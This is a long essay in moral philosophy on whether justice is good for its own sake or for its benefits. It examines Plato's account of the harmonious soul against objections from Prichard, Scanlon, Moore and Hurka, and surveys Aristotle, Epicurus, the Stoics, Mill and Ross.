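Tilley (2008), in *Reasons, Rational Requirements, and the Putative Pseudo-Question "Why Be Moral?"*, gives another ground for doubting that step. Philosophers often assume that people who ask "Why be moral?" already know they have moral reasons and doubt only whether to pay attention to them. Tilley points out that some may want any reason to do what morality requires, such as telling the truth, in which case a moral reason could be informative. In Copp's story, Aurelia might learn that the old man is poor and needs the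 money for dinner, and decide to warn him. But this doesn't help much with the people Glaucon speaks for, who know that theft hurts its victims and envy the thief anyway.

### Two descriptions of harmony

Plato's account of harmony faces the same dilemma, because he can describe harmony in more than one way. He might say that reason rules in a just soul, as it ought to. If this "ought" is a moral one, he assumes that being moral is good, which is what he was trying to explain. If he means only that people are better off when reason rules, he avoids the circularity but again appeals to the benefits of justice, which Prichard would say are the wrong kind of reason to be just. In both cases the description already includes the idea that the arrangement is good, so it doesn't explain why it is good.

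Plato might instead describe harmony as a lack of conflict between the parts of the soul. A psychologist with no views about ethics could check whether a person had it, and its appeal is easy to see. But a contented thief may have it too. And if a dead man's heirs have a right to his gold, the holder's peace of mind seems irrelevant to whether he should give it to them.

Plato's best description of harmony is probably somewhere between "reason ought to rule" and "the parts don't quarrel". Reason should rule because it alone looks after the whole soul, while appetite seeks only its own satisfaction. This explains more than the first description, and it is closer to justice than the second because it describes fair treatment of each part. But it covers only the parts of one person, not how that person treats others, such as the heirs.

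Copp imagines announcing a rule of "moon-love", which requires everyone to dance outdoors at midnight whenever there is a full moon. His followers say they have moon-love reasons to dance, but these reasons don't justify anything. Anyone who proposes a standard has to explain why it matters whether people meet it. Copp thinks philosophers who base morality on rationality merely postpone the problem, because they have to explain why being rational matters. Similarly, if justice matters because it is harmony, Plato must explain why harmony matters. He can point to the pleasures of understanding and to freedom from fear and regret. These are real attractions, but they have less to do with justice than harmony does.

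### Empty explanations and belittling ones

Critics sometimes complain that an explanation like Plato's "trivializes" justice. This can mean that the explanation is empty, like that of the candidate for a medical degree in a Molière play who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". It can also mean that the explanation makes justice seem less important than it is. Someone who says that funerals are worth attending because one meets useful people there has missed the point of funerals, even though what he says is informative and perhaps true.

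The claim that justice is good because it puts the soul in its proper order may be empty. The claim that justice is good because it keeps you calm isn't empty, but it belittles justice by treating it as a means to the just person's own comfort. If Plato named a definite benefit, such as sounder sleep, his account would be less empty but more belittling. Critics should therefore specify which fault they mean, since a reply to one may make the other worse.

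An example makes the belittling version easier to assess. A man finds a wallet containing £300 and an address on a train. He cycles across town to return it, and when the owner thanks him, he explains that keeping it would have disturbed the order of his soul. The owner might feel slightly insulted, even though she has her money back. Prichard would agree that the man did what he ought to do, because in his view a person who pays his bills only because he is afraid of the county court has done what he ought, though not *as* he ought.

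Inner order isn't a bad thing to want, but the man's reason for acting has nothing to do with the wallet's owner. If a pill could have settled his soul just as well, he would have had no reason to make the journey. If another passenger had picked up the wallet first and returned it, someone who cared about the owner would have been just as glad, but this man would have missed a chance to exercise his virtue.

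Hurka makes a similar point about Aristotle, and it is the most careful version of the charge that Greek ethics is egoistic. He accepts that Aristotle didn't recommend virtue for the sake of pleasure. But he argues that if I should relieve a woman's pain ultimately because *my* life will be better for it, then a duty that seemed to be about her is really about me, however noble that better life is. Aristotle says that a good man may let a friend perform a fine action, since giving up the opportunity can be finer still. Hurka imagines two such friends beside a drowning man, each urging the other to rescue him because each wants the greater share of nobility for himself.

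The charge has some support in the *Republic*. Socrates says that the just man calls an action just if it preserves or helps to produce the harmony of his soul (443e). If he also acts for that reason, he is uncomfortably like the man with the wallet. Yet the philosophers agree to govern because they owe it to the city, and Socrates doesn't mention their own harmony as a reason. Plato never clearly says which of these reasons motivates a just person in ordinary cases.

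Prichard accepted that people have a duty to improve their own character by overcoming their timidity and greed, and that nobody else can do it for them. But this is one duty among many. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* he said of Aristotle's *Ethics* that an account of the virtuous character can tell us only about the duty to become better people. Expecting more from it would mean thinking that "our only business in life was self-improvement". The same is true of Plato's account of the harmonious soul, unless he can show that every other duty follows from it.

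### Moore's open question

A different problem arises if Plato is *defining* goodness as harmony. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* that "good" cannot mean "pleasant", because someone who knows that something is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the words meant the same, this would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore used this argument, known as the open question argument, against other definitions of "good" as well.

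The open question argument works against harmony too. We can know that the parts of a man's soul cooperate without friction and still wonder whether that is good, particularly if he is a contented thief. So "good" doesn't mean "harmonious". The question seems less open if harmony means rule by a reason that knows what is good for the whole soul, but only because the description now includes the word "good". Scanlon's dilemma offers the same choice between a description that leaves out goodness and one that already contains it.

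The open question argument is about what words mean, but some true identities are not true by definition. Someone who understands the word "water" can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. If Plato thinks that goodness is unity, he might call this a discovery rather than a definition, as Penner does with the claim that justice is a condition of the soul. He would then need evidence for it, just as chemists needed evidence that water is H₂O.

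But Plato can say what *makes* a soul good without saying what goodness is. One can sensibly ask whether a sharp knife is a good one, since it might be badly balanced, yet sharpness is part of what makes knives good. Similarly, harmony might make a soul good even though "good" and "harmonious" mean different things. Moore himself allowed that all good things might share some other property. He objected to philosophers who concluded that this property was goodness itself.

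Moore's argument therefore threatens only a definition that Plato doesn't need. But it gives us no reason to believe that harmony makes a soul good. That claim has to rest on what we think of particular souls. The tyrant's soul supports the claim, but the contented thief's seems to count against it.

### Living with others on fair terms

Rieder points out that Scanlon's dilemma isn't strict, because triviality and irrelevance both come in degrees. "Because it's your duty" explains slightly more than "because the fact that an act is wrong is a reason not to do it", and "because it will make you happy" is more relevant to morality than "because it will use more of your facial muscles". So the second and third steps of the argument are too strong. This helps Plato, who can say that a soul in which reason cares for every part is neither a mere restatement of justice nor a mere comfort. But an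 explanation that falls between the two may still be somewhat trivial and somewhat irrelevant.

Scanlon's own answer appeals to a relationship with other people. On his theory, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. People have a reason not to act wrongly because it is worth living with others on terms they could not reasonably reject, a relationship Scanlon calls "mutual recognition". Acting justly is part of this relationship, not a means to it, because the relationship consists in treating people in ways one could justify to them. He thinks this explains why we feel estranged from others when we realize we can't justify what we have done.

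Mutual recognition is also a kind of harmony, but between people rather than within one person. If the man with the wallet returned it for this reason, he would say that he couldn't have justified himself to its owner if he had kept it. That is a much better reason to give her than worry about his own soul.

Rieder doubts that Scanlon's appeal to mutual recognition escapes the dilemma. He finds mutual recognition appealing largely because he already finds acting rightly appealing. It is the relationship people have when they treat one another as morality requires, so without its moral content there may be little left to want. Scanlon has explained why those who care about morality have reason to act morally, but not why anyone should care about morality.

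Copp tests Scanlon's theory on Gyges. The king would reject any principle that allowed Gyges to overthrow him, and Gyges would reject any principle that forbade it. Each stands to lose a life of power and love. Scanlon can't settle the matter by saying that Gyges has no right to the throne, because he wants to explain right and wrong by what people can reasonably reject, not the reverse. Copp adds that even if reasonable people would side with the king, Gyges might not want to reach an agreement with anyone, in which case it is unclear why their verdict should matter to him.

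Scanlon could fairly answer that he never set out to convert people like Gyges. As Rieder explains, Scanlon wanted to clarify the value of acting rightly without presupposing it, which is a different task from persuading someone who is determined not to care. Plato is more ambitious, because he thinks that even Gyges would have been better off not killing the king. If the appeal to harmony works, it gives Gyges a reason to be just even if he doesn't need other people's agreement, because he still has to live with the state of his own soul.

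### Whether duty and interest are separate

The dilemma also assumes that we can sort considerations into moral and non-moral ones. Mark LeBar questions this on Plato's behalf in *Prichard vs. Plato* (2007). He argues that Prichard assumed that duty and interest are entirely distinct and that we already know what each includes. According to LeBar, Plato accepted neither assumption.

In the *Republic*, people have to revise their ideas of both duty and interest. Cephalus's definition of justice fails in the case of the friend who has gone mad. Thrasymachus thinks a tyrant has everything a person could want, and Book 9 describes what it might be like to be one. If both ideas can change, Plato may be using each to work out what the other involves, rather than replacing duty with interest.

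LeBar compares this with a method philosophers call *wide reflective equilibrium*. We start with judgements about particular cases, general principles and views about human nature, and adjust them all until they support one another. None of them is the foundation for the rest. Similarly, in a crossword, an answer across can make us more confident of an answer down, and vice versa, even if we weren't certain of either at the start. LeBar also cites the philosopher John McDowell, who objected to explaining moral ideas by prudential ones and also to the reverse.

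This is a strong reply to Prichard's charge that Plato offers people a bribe. People would want a bribe whatever they thought of the act, whereas on LeBar's interpretation they can't fully understand what is good for them until they understand justice. But the reply makes it harder to satisfy Glaucon. He asked for a comparison between two lives, and if being just is already part of what "a good life" means, the unjust man can complain that Socrates decided the result in advance. Views can also support one another and all be wrong, as those of a thoughtful admirer of tyrants might. *Prichard vs. Plato* claims only that we can understand ancient philosophers' disputes as attempts to make their views support one another, not that they saw themselves as using this method.

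It also does not completely answer Hurka. Even if nobody can say what is good for me without mentioning justice, "because it is good for me" is still an odd answer to the question of why I should relieve a stranger's pain.

### Acting for one reason and benefiting for another

That answer is strange as an explanation of what moves a just person, though perhaps less so of why it is good to be one. Parents get up at night for a crying baby because the baby is crying. Loving their children may also make their lives better, but a father who got up in order to have a better life would lack the kind of love that makes life better.

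Rieder uses a division like this to solve the dilemma. He imagines asking a woman why she has never murdered anyone, and she answers that it would probably have affected her relationships with her partner and friends. We would be dismayed by this reason, but her relationships may still be part of why it is good to be someone who doesn't murder people. Rieder thinks that philosophers have wrongly looked for a single reason to be moral, and that two explanations can each answer part of the question. Moral people act on the value of living with others on terms those others could accept. A different good explains why that way of living is attractive even to someone who sets morality aside.

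Rieder chooses close relationships as this second good. He borrows Scanlon's example of a friend who says he would steal a kidney for you if you needed one. Such a friend would be unnerving, since his offer means that he leaves your own kidneys alone only because he happens to like you. People become easy to hurt when they reveal secrets to those close to them, so they have good reason to avoid anyone who doesn't respect others in general. Rieder argues that respecting others reliably removes an obstacle to friendship, and that this is enough to give people a reason to do it. He doesn't claim that immoral people can never have close friends.

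Rieder admits that friendship may give no reason to be just to someone whom nobody would befriend anyway, such as a member of a hated group or an insufferable person. Glaucon's just man is in this position, because everyone thinks he is a criminal. The successful unjust man seems trustworthy, so people confide in him. Friendship therefore gives people a stronger reason to seem just than to be just, which was Adeimantus's complaint about fathers who praise a good reputation. Rieder can still appeal to mutual recognition, which he agrees is worth having for its own sake, but he introduced friendship because he thought mutual recognition didn't explain enough.

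Harmony might serve this purpose better than friendship, since a man can have an orderly soul even if everyone hates him. Plato could then say that a just man returns a wallet because it belongs to someone else, and that it is good to be a man for whom this is reason enough, because his soul is in order. David Schmidtz notes that the British philosopher Philippa Foot once agreed with Plato that if justice is not good for the just person, moralists who recommend it are committing a fraud. Thrasymachus suspects such a fraud, and the benefit of harmony would answer his suspicion without becoming the just man's motive. Similarly, a woman might want to be sure that her fiancé isn't after her money without that being her reason for marrying him.

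Prichard could accept part of this. He thought a person can repay a kindness both because he wants to and because he ought to, and that the best people act from both motives. He would insist that wanting to repay it doesn't explain why the person ought to, but this is consistent with the division between motive and benefit.

The division is harder to find in Plato. His just man judges actions by their effect on harmony, and Plato wants reason to rule with knowledge, so a fully just person must understand why justice is good. Such a person can't keep the explanation out of his mind while he acts. If he thinks he cares about the owner of the wallet because caring is good for his soul, he may start to care less about the owner. The division works only if he can know the explanation without weakening his motive.

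### Williams on making an intrinsic good

Williams's proposal about intrinsic goodness offers a way to do this. He thought philosophers had gained little from treating intrinsic goodness as self-explanatory. In the passage reprinted in *Good-makers and good-takers*, he says we have *constructed* an intrinsic good when we need to value a thing for its own sake and can make sense of valuing it that way. For example, a woman who has read why people need trustworthiness can agree with the explanation and still keep her promises because she made them.

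One might worry that a useful illusion would also pass Williams's test. Imagine a village that gets its water from a spring below a grove. The villagers believe the grove is sacred, so nobody cuts wood there and the water stays clean. They need to value the grove for its own sake, because if they valued it only for the water, each family would take a few branches, assuming these made no difference, until no trees were left. The grove therefore meets the first condition, but it seems wrong to conclude that the villagers' need has made it intrinsically good.

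The answer depends on what it means to "make sense" of valuing something. If the villagers only have to explain why they value the grove, they can easily do so, but so could people with almost any useful illusion. Williams must have meant more than this. He insists that when we construct an intrinsic good, we are not "pretending" that it is one. We would be pretending if we didn't really need it, or couldn't really make sense of it in this way.

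A more demanding interpretation is that people must be able to keep valuing the thing after they understand why they need to, and to say why it deserves to be valued. The grove may fail this test, because once the villagers stop believing that a god lives there, they may find that they care only about the water. Trustworthiness does better, because someone who learns why societies depend on it can still admire a person who keeps a difficult promise, and can cite her respect for the people relying on her as the reason.

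This version excludes many illusions, but it requires judgements about what deserves to be valued, and Williams's test doesn't provide them. It may also allow illusions that fit well with people's other beliefs. Aristocrats who fought duels could explain why men in their position needed to value honour for its own sake, and could connect honour with courage and self-respect. Perhaps honour really was an intrinsic good for them. Anyone who thinks they were mistaken needs a further standard, and might then ask whether justice meets it.

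The word "we" causes a second difficulty. People in general need others to be trustworthy, but it doesn't follow that each person needs to be trustworthy himself. The Lydians needed Gyges not to murder their king, but Gyges didn't need to be trustworthy because he could make himself invisible. Copp acknowledges a similar limit in his own theory. He thinks the function of morality is to help people with scarce resources and limited sympathy for one another live together peacefully. This explains why a society has reason to want a moral code, and it gives moral reasons a point that the rules of moon-love lack. But he says it doesn't show that being moral is rational for each individual.

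Plato's account of the soul could fill this gap. If nobody can have an orderly soul without caring about justice for its own sake, then Gyges needs to care about it too, whatever his neighbours need from him. He would also have to value it as more than a treatment for his soul, so explaining its value this way would not diminish it. But this argument depends on a claim about how human minds work, and we can't use Williams's test to find out whether that claim is true.

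## Virtue as an end or a means after Plato

Plato thought that calm and pleasure come with justice, so he never had to say plainly whether justice would be worth having without them. Later philosophers were more definite, though they usually asked about virtue in general and treated justice as one virtue among several. Aristotle and the Stoics thought virtue would be worth having even if it brought a person nothing further, while Epicurus thought it would not. Mill, Moore, Ross and Hurka gave more complicated answers.

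### Virtue as a part of happiness

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we choose every virtue both for itself, since we would choose it even if nothing resulted from it, and for the sake of happiness (1097b).

These claims conflict if choosing something for the sake of happiness means using it as a tool. They are compatible if virtuous activity is part of happiness, and Aristotle goes on to define the human good as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. Similarly, someone on a walking holiday walks for the sake of the holiday, and the walking is most of what the holiday consists of.

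The sentence at 1097b doesn't settle the matter, because Aristotle adds there that we expect to become happy by means of the virtues. He is clearer in Book 6, where he says wisdom would be worth choosing even if it produced nothing, because it is the virtue of a part of the soul. He thinks it does produce happiness, but "as health produces health", not as medicine does. A patient takes medicine before she is well and stops once she recovers, whereas being well consists in health.

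Aristotle kept some of what Plato said about harmony. In Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that a good man's opinions agree with one another and that he wants the same things with his whole soul, while bad people are in conflict with themselves. But he defines justice by how people treat one another, and he says at the end of Book 5 that we can speak of justice between the parts of one person only as a metaphor. So, unlike Plato, he doesn't need to prove that someone with an orderly soul will treat others justly, for example by returning deposits.

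Aristotle also concedes to Glaucon that a virtuous person may not be happy. A person could have virtue while asleep or suffering terribly, and Aristotle says that nobody would call such a person happy except to defend a theory at all costs. In Book 7 he says that people who call a good man happy on the rack are talking nonsense. He thinks virtuous *activity* makes a life happy, and torture prevents most of it. But he also says in Book 1 that a happy man can never become miserable, because he will never do anything hateful or mean. So he can tell Glaucon that the tortured man still has something worth having and that the successful unjust man isn't happy either, but it is less clear that he can call the tortured man better off.

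### Whether the good person is after nobility

In Book 9 Aristotle argues that a good man should love himself most of all. Ordinary selfish people take more than their share of money, honours and bodily pleasures. A good man gives these up for his friends and may even die for them. Aristotle says that he gains nobility by doing so, and that this is the greater good.

To many readers this sounds like a refined kind of selfishness. Um (2023), drawing on Bernard Williams, describes a "morally self-indulgent" person, who is concerned mainly with her own virtue when she should be concerned with the good of other people.

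Aristotle has some good answers to the charge that his view of virtue is self-indulgent. He says that people compete for money because it is limited, but that the whole community would benefit if everyone tried to act nobly. He also says that a friend wishes another person well for that person's sake, even if nobody will ever know, and that a just man does just acts for their own sake.

Suppose a woman can save two strangers by making a dull anonymous phone call, or save one by a heroic swim. If she cares mainly about having a noble life, the swim seems more attractive. Aristotle would surely say that the phone call is nobler, because it is what a good person would do. He would be right, but it is hard to see what makes the call nobler except that it saves more people. If so, the call is nobler because of the strangers' lives, and her basic reason for helping has to do with them. Aristotle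 can accept this about her motives, but less easily as an account of why virtue matters, because he explains that by virtue's place in the virtuous person's own happiness.

### Virtue as medicine

Epicurus (341–270 BC) thought virtue was good only for what it brings. According to Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives and opinions, he held that we choose the virtues for pleasure, as we take medicine for health. Glaucon says most people also think justice is good only for its results, but Epicurus, unlike them, doesn't think it need be a burden.

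Epicurus defined pleasure as freedom from pain in the body and trouble in the mind. He thought that bread and water give the greatest pleasure to someone who is hungry, and that sober thinking about which desires to follow makes a life pleasant, while endless drinking parties don't. He considered virtue the only thing necessary for pleasure, since we can replace any particular food with another. In practice, he recommended virtue about as strongly as Aristotle did.

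The difference appears when we imagine virtue failing to produce pleasure. In *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus says that if the pleasures of profligate people freed them from fear and taught them to limit their desires, we would have no reason to fault these people. He doesn't think this ever happens, but he accepts what would follow if it did.

Epicurus, like Glaucon in his story of the truce, treats justice as an agreement not to harm or be harmed. It doesn't exist among animals or tribes that can't make such agreements. He says injustice is "not in itself an evil", but is bad because the wrongdoer fears being caught by those who punish such offences. Even someone who has escaped detection ten thousand times, he adds, can't be confident of escaping it for the rest of his life.

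This last claim may be true, but people can be unsure of something without being afraid of it. Many airline passengers sleep through the flight even though they can't be certain that the plane will land safely. If fear is all that is wrong with injustice, then there is nothing wrong with it for a person who feels no fear, and a person who does feel it could remedy it as well with an anxiety pill as by being honest.

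### Wrongdoers who aren't afraid

The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero (106–43 BC) presses this objection in *De Finibus*. He tells his Epicurean friend Torquatus to imagine a shrewd wrongdoer instead of a timid one who torments himself. The shrewd one judges everything by its usefulness and knows how to cheat people without a witness.

Cicero had met someone rather like this. Quintus Fadius Gallus left his estate to a man named Sextilius, and wrote in his will that he had asked Sextilius to pass it on to Fadius's daughter. Sextilius told a meeting of his friends that Fadius had never asked him to do this, and that he had sworn to uphold the Voconian law, which restricted what women could inherit. None of them believed his denial, but they couldn't prove he was lying, and they advised him to give the daughter no more than the law allowed. Sextilius kept a large fortune. Cicero says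 he wasn't in the least uneasy about it afterwards and was delighted to be rich.

The case is good evidence that a man can betray a trust without fear. It is a weaker counterexample to Epicurus's account of injustice, because Sextilius kept the money openly and with the law on his side. An Epicurean could say that he had broken no agreement that anyone was going to enforce, so he had nothing to fear. But this reply makes Epicurus's position worse, because it suggests that Sextilius did nothing unjust, when most people will think that he robbed the daughter.

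Cicero contrasts him with Sextus Peducaeus. A rich man named Plotius had asked Peducaeus to give his estate to his widow and had told nobody else, not even her. After Plotius died, Peducaeus went to the widow, told her of the request, and handed everything over. Cicero thinks that Torquatus would have done the same and that Epicurus himself might have. He concludes that their characters are better than their theory. He also borrows an example from the Greek philosopher Carneades. If you knew that a snake was hidden where someone was about to sit down, and you would profit from his death, it would be wicked not to warn him, although no court could convict you for keeping quiet.

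Vander Waerdt thinks that Epicurus's critics misrepresented him. In *The Justice of the Epicurean Wise Man* (1987), he argues that fear of punishment restrains only people who don't understand what is good for them. A wise Epicurean needs no such restraint, because he knows that his natural desires are easy to satisfy and that the desire for wealth has no limit. He would gain nothing by cheating, so he won't cheat even in secret. Epicurus's successor Hermarchus similarly said that people wouldn't need laws if they could all see what was to their advantage and keep it in mind.

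This theory is more attractive, and it explains why a wise Epicurean isn't like Sextilius. But it is much the same argument from quiet appetites that Plato needed, and it too fails to explain why a man with no interest in money should seek out a widow to give her money she isn't expecting. Some natural desires are also urgent. If bread gives a hungry person the greatest possible pleasure, a hungry Epicurean outside an unattended bakery has something to gain by stealing.

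Epicurus seems to have noticed the difficulty. In *Adversus Coloten*, the Greek writer Plutarch reports that Epicurus asked whether a wise man would break the law if he were sure nobody would find out, and found the question hard to answer. Plutarch took this as an admission of guilt. But Epicurus may have had a more innocent reason, since he thought that laws which don't benefit the community aren't just. *Social Contract in Epicureanism* makes a related distinction between laws, which are decrees, and the agreement that constitutes justice. A wise man might therefore break a harmful law without being unjust, but this doesn't resolve the bakery case.

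### Enough for happiness

Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. Diogenes Laertius reports in Book 7 that the Stoics called virtue a consistent disposition, worth choosing for itself and not out of hope or fear. So far Aristotle could agree. But the Stoics also thought that virtue is enough for happiness, because nothing else is good. Diogenes gives one of their arguments:

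1. What is good always benefits people and never harms them, just as what is hot warms things and never cools them.
2. Wealth and health sometimes harm people, since people can use them badly.
3. So wealth and health aren't good.

The Stoics called health and wealth "preferred", meaning that it is reasonable to take them when we can do so without vice. But they held that having them doesn't make anyone happier. Cato, the Stoic speaker in Book 3 of Cicero's *De Finibus Bonorum et Malorum*, compares adding them to virtue with adding a drop of honey to the Aegean Sea.

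The first step of the argument is doubtful. Rain helps a crop in spring and ruins it at harvest, so it seems natural to call rain good in one case and bad in the other. The Stoics needed a reason to deny that something can be good in one situation and not in another. Without one, we can conclude at most that wealth and health are good only for people who use them well.

Stoic consistency differs from Plato's harmony between reason, spirit and appetite because the leading Stoics thought that an adult's mind is rational throughout. They held that anger and greed are mistaken judgements rather than impulses from another part of the soul. When Leontius stares at the corpses, Plato thinks appetite has overcome reason. A Stoic would say that Leontius's reason has wavered between two opinions about whether looking is worthwhile. For the Stoics, virtue therefore consists of judgements that fit together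 over a whole life and also fit the way the world is.

The second requirement is important because a contented thief's judgements might be consistent with one another. The Stoics thought that nature gives animals an attachment to themselves and their young, and that in human beings this attachment can grow to include everyone. They derived justice from it, so a life that agrees with nature includes concern for other people. Plato had no such direct link between harmony and the treatment of others. The Stoic link depends on the claim about nature, though, and it is natural to care little about strangers as well as to love one's children.

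The Stoic view's most striking consequence for Glaucon's challenge is that the just man is happy even on the rack. In the earlier example, being just adds 3 to a person's life, seeming just adds 10, and torture subtracts 20. The Stoics would replace both the 10 and the minus 20 with 0. The just man then has the better life, whatever happens to him.

If torture doesn't make its victim's life worse, as the Stoic view implies, it isn't obvious why torturing people is unjust. Gyges took the king of Lydia's throne and life, and according to the Stoics neither was a good. They could compare justice to a ball game, as the later Stoic Epictetus compared life in general. The ball is worth nothing, but people can still play well or badly with it. The comparison explains how we can act well or badly with things that have no value in themselves, but not why cruelty is so much worse than a foul. The natural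 explanation, which a Stoic can't accept, is that pain is bad for the person who feels it.

### How a means becomes an end

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) held, much as Epicurus had, that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1861), allows that virtue can be more than a means to happiness, because people who love virtue for its own sake desire it as *part* of their happiness. Virtue isn't part of happiness to begin with, but it can become so.

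Mill used money to explain how people come to value virtue for its own sake. At first money is no more desirable than glittering pebbles, and people want it only for what it buys. They come to associate having money with getting what they want, and some end up wanting to have it more than they want to spend it. Honesty might develop in the same way. A boy tells the truth because his parents punish lying. He finds that people trust him and likes being trusted, and by the time he is forty he can't bear to lie even when nobody would find out.

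This is a plausible account of how people come to *desire* virtue as an end, but it doesn't show that virtue is worth desiring that way, because the same process leads misers to desire money as an end. If virtue, like money, were good only for what it brings, someone who valued honesty for its own sake would be making the miser's mistake, though with more useful results.

Mill said that love of money often makes a person harmful to others, whereas nothing makes him such a blessing to them as a disinterested love of virtue. This is a good reason to bring children up to love virtue, and a better one than the fathers in Adeimantus's speech gave their sons. But it shows that loving virtue is useful, not that virtue is good in itself. The same reason would justify encouraging a disinterested love of stamp collecting if that made people equally helpful.

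Mill could answer that people need no proof that what they love deserves to be loved. Once a man loves honesty, he will be unhappy if he loses it, just as a person who loves music will be unhappy if she goes deaf. This seems right about the honest man, but it does little to answer Glaucon, because Gyges never came to love justice and so lost nothing when he killed the king.

Moore thought that even the claim about desire was confused. He argued in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that Mill contradicts himself by holding both that people desire only pleasure and that they sometimes desire money for itself. Mill tries to avoid the contradiction by calling money a part of happiness, but Moore objected that Mill defines happiness as pleasant feelings, and coins aren't feelings.

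Mill presumably meant that the miser's enjoyment of having money is part of his happiness. That is sensible, but it brings back the original problem. Mill says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because they find it pleasant to be aware of having it, or painful to be aware of lacking it. If the pleasant awareness is what they want, virtue is a cause of it and not a part of it. Mill's account would be more convincing if he dropped the claim that happiness consists only of pleasure and said, much as Aristotle did, that a life can go well partly because it contains virtue.

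### Moore's honesty

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of the same book, Moore agrees with Aristotle that a virtue is a habitual disposition to act in certain ways. Calling a disposition a virtue also praises it, and Moore says we can praise something as good in itself or as a means to good. He thinks most virtues deserve praise only as a means.

Moore's example was his own honesty. He habitually didn't steal, even when some other people would have been strongly tempted. He did this roughly as a good driver stops at red lights, without having anything particular in mind. It is very useful for as many people as possible to be like this, but Moore claimed that neither his disposition nor anything he did because of it had any intrinsic value.

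He made an exception for people whose habits involve certain feelings. If a woman keeps her promises because she loves the good that keeping them does, or hates the harm that breaking them would do, her state of mind contains something good in itself. That value belongs to the feeling, and a habit without it is good only as a means.

This reverses Plato's ranking. Plato's just man returns his friend's gold without a struggle because he is hardly tempted. On Moore's view, that fact has no value by itself. It matters whether the man cares about the heirs, and Plato says little about that.

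However, Moore may have undervalued his own honesty. If he had discovered that he had taken someone else's umbrella by mistake, he would presumably have been upset, and not only because he had broken a habit. A person who leaves other people's property alone without thinking about it may still care about those people, and the feeling appears when something goes wrong. If this caring is part of the disposition to be honest, ordinary honesty often has the feature that Moore thought valuable. He showed that *mere* habit isn't worth having for its own sake, which is probably true.

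### Ross's worlds

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who also translated the *Nicomachean Ethics*, rated virtue much higher. He thought there were four intrinsic goods: virtue, pleasure, the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous, and knowledge. He could think of nothing else that was good in itself, except combinations of these.

To show that virtue is good in itself, Ross imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everyone is virtuous and one where everyone is vicious. Virtuous people normally make one another's lives more pleasant, so to keep the amounts equal, their world must also have something like worse weather or more disease. Ross was confident that the virtuous world would still be better. If he was right, virtue has value beyond the pleasure it produces.

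Most people probably share Ross's judgement, but it is hard to be sure what it is based on. Other people's kindness has made a difference to us all our lives, and we may be unable to ignore this when asked to hold pleasure constant. Evolution could also have made people admire those they could rely on, whether or not reliability is valuable in itself. These doubts weaken Ross's evidence but do not refute it, since similar explanations are available for many moral beliefs, including ones that hardly anyone wants to give up.

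Ross also claimed that virtue is better than *any* amount of pleasure. Comparing the two worlds doesn't support this, because when everything else is equal, even a very small good makes one world better than the other. If we could either cure every migraine on earth or make one man slightly more honest, most of us would cure the migraines, and it is hard to believe we would be choosing the lesser good.

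### Happiness that people deserve

Ross lists the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous as a separate item, so it needs its own comparison. Suppose two worlds each contain only Anna, who is kind, and Boris, who is cruel. Both get their pleasure from harmless things like sunshine, because Ross thought pleasure in cruelty was bad anyway.

| | Anna's pleasure | Boris's pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
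| **First world** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Second world** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Both worlds contain the same total pleasure, and Anna is as virtuous and Boris as vicious in one as in the other. Ross would still say that the first world is better, because happiness there goes to Anna, who deserves it. The extra value isn't in either person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he later called justice a "situational good", which consists in relations between individuals and not in anything that one of them does or enjoys.

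Justice can be good in two ways, as a virtue of persons and as a feature of states of affairs. Plato discusses both just people and just cities, but he doesn't use "justice" in either case as Ross does, to mean that happiness matches desert. Ross's sense covers only one part of the ordinary idea. If a dead man's heirs are scoundrels, it is still just to give them his gold, because it belongs to them, whether or not they deserve to enjoy it.

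People who hear about Glaucon's two lives feel sorry for the just man on the rack and envy the unjust man feasting with his friends, but they also think it is wrong that things turned out this way. Ross's view helps explain this reaction, and implies that they are right. Plato's position looks slightly strange by comparison. If the just are happier than the unjust whatever happens to them, then those who deserve more happiness always have it, and there is less to complain about in Glaucon's story than there seems to be.

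But Ross gives the man on the rack no reason to be glad that he is just. His justice makes the world better in one way, because it adds virtue, but worse in another, because a vicious man on the rack would be getting something closer to what he deserved.

### Loving what is good

Ross says that virtue is good, and Hurka has tried to explain why. Hurka starts with a list of goods other than virtue, such as pleasure and knowledge, and adds a rule, which Um quotes from Hurka's 2001 book *Virtue, Vice, and Value*: if something is intrinsically good, then loving it for itself is also intrinsically good. "Loving" includes wanting it, trying to bring it about and being pleased by it. Corresponding rules make it good to hate what is evil, and evil to love what is evil or to hate what is good.

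Suppose a man called Paul is recovering from a painful operation, and let his relief from pain have a value of 10.

- His neighbour Ruth has been doing his shopping. She is delighted that he feels better, for his sake. By Hurka's rule her delight is good too, and he thinks that loving a good is always worth less than the good itself, so we might give it 4.
- Ruth's brother admires her kindness and is pleased that she has it. Since her attitude is good, his pleasure in it is also good, with a value of perhaps 1.
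- Another neighbour has always disliked Paul and is sorry that he is no longer in pain. His regret is evil, because it is hatred of something good.

Ruth's attitude doesn't get its value from its effects. If Paul had died despite all her shopping, it would still have been good of her to want him to recover. So virtue is worth having as an end even when nothing comes of it. But its value depends on the value of something outside it, since loving Paul's recovery wouldn't be good if recovery weren't good. "Final value" is a better term for this than Hurka's "intrinsically good", which isn't obviously right in the strict sense of "intrinsic". A critic like Tucker might even call the value derivative.

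The numbers also help explain what is wrong with self-indulgence. If Ruth is more pleased by her own kindness than by Paul's recovery, she cares more about the 4 than about the 10. She isn't wrong to care about being kind, but she should care more about his recovery. Hurka thinks that virtue ethics can't explain this fault because it treats virtue as basic. His own theory can, because it treats virtue as a response to other goods and as less important than they are. Treating virtue as a response to other goods also lets him explain why cruelty is bad, which was awkward for the Stoics. If virtue were the only good, a person who loved what was good could love only virtue.

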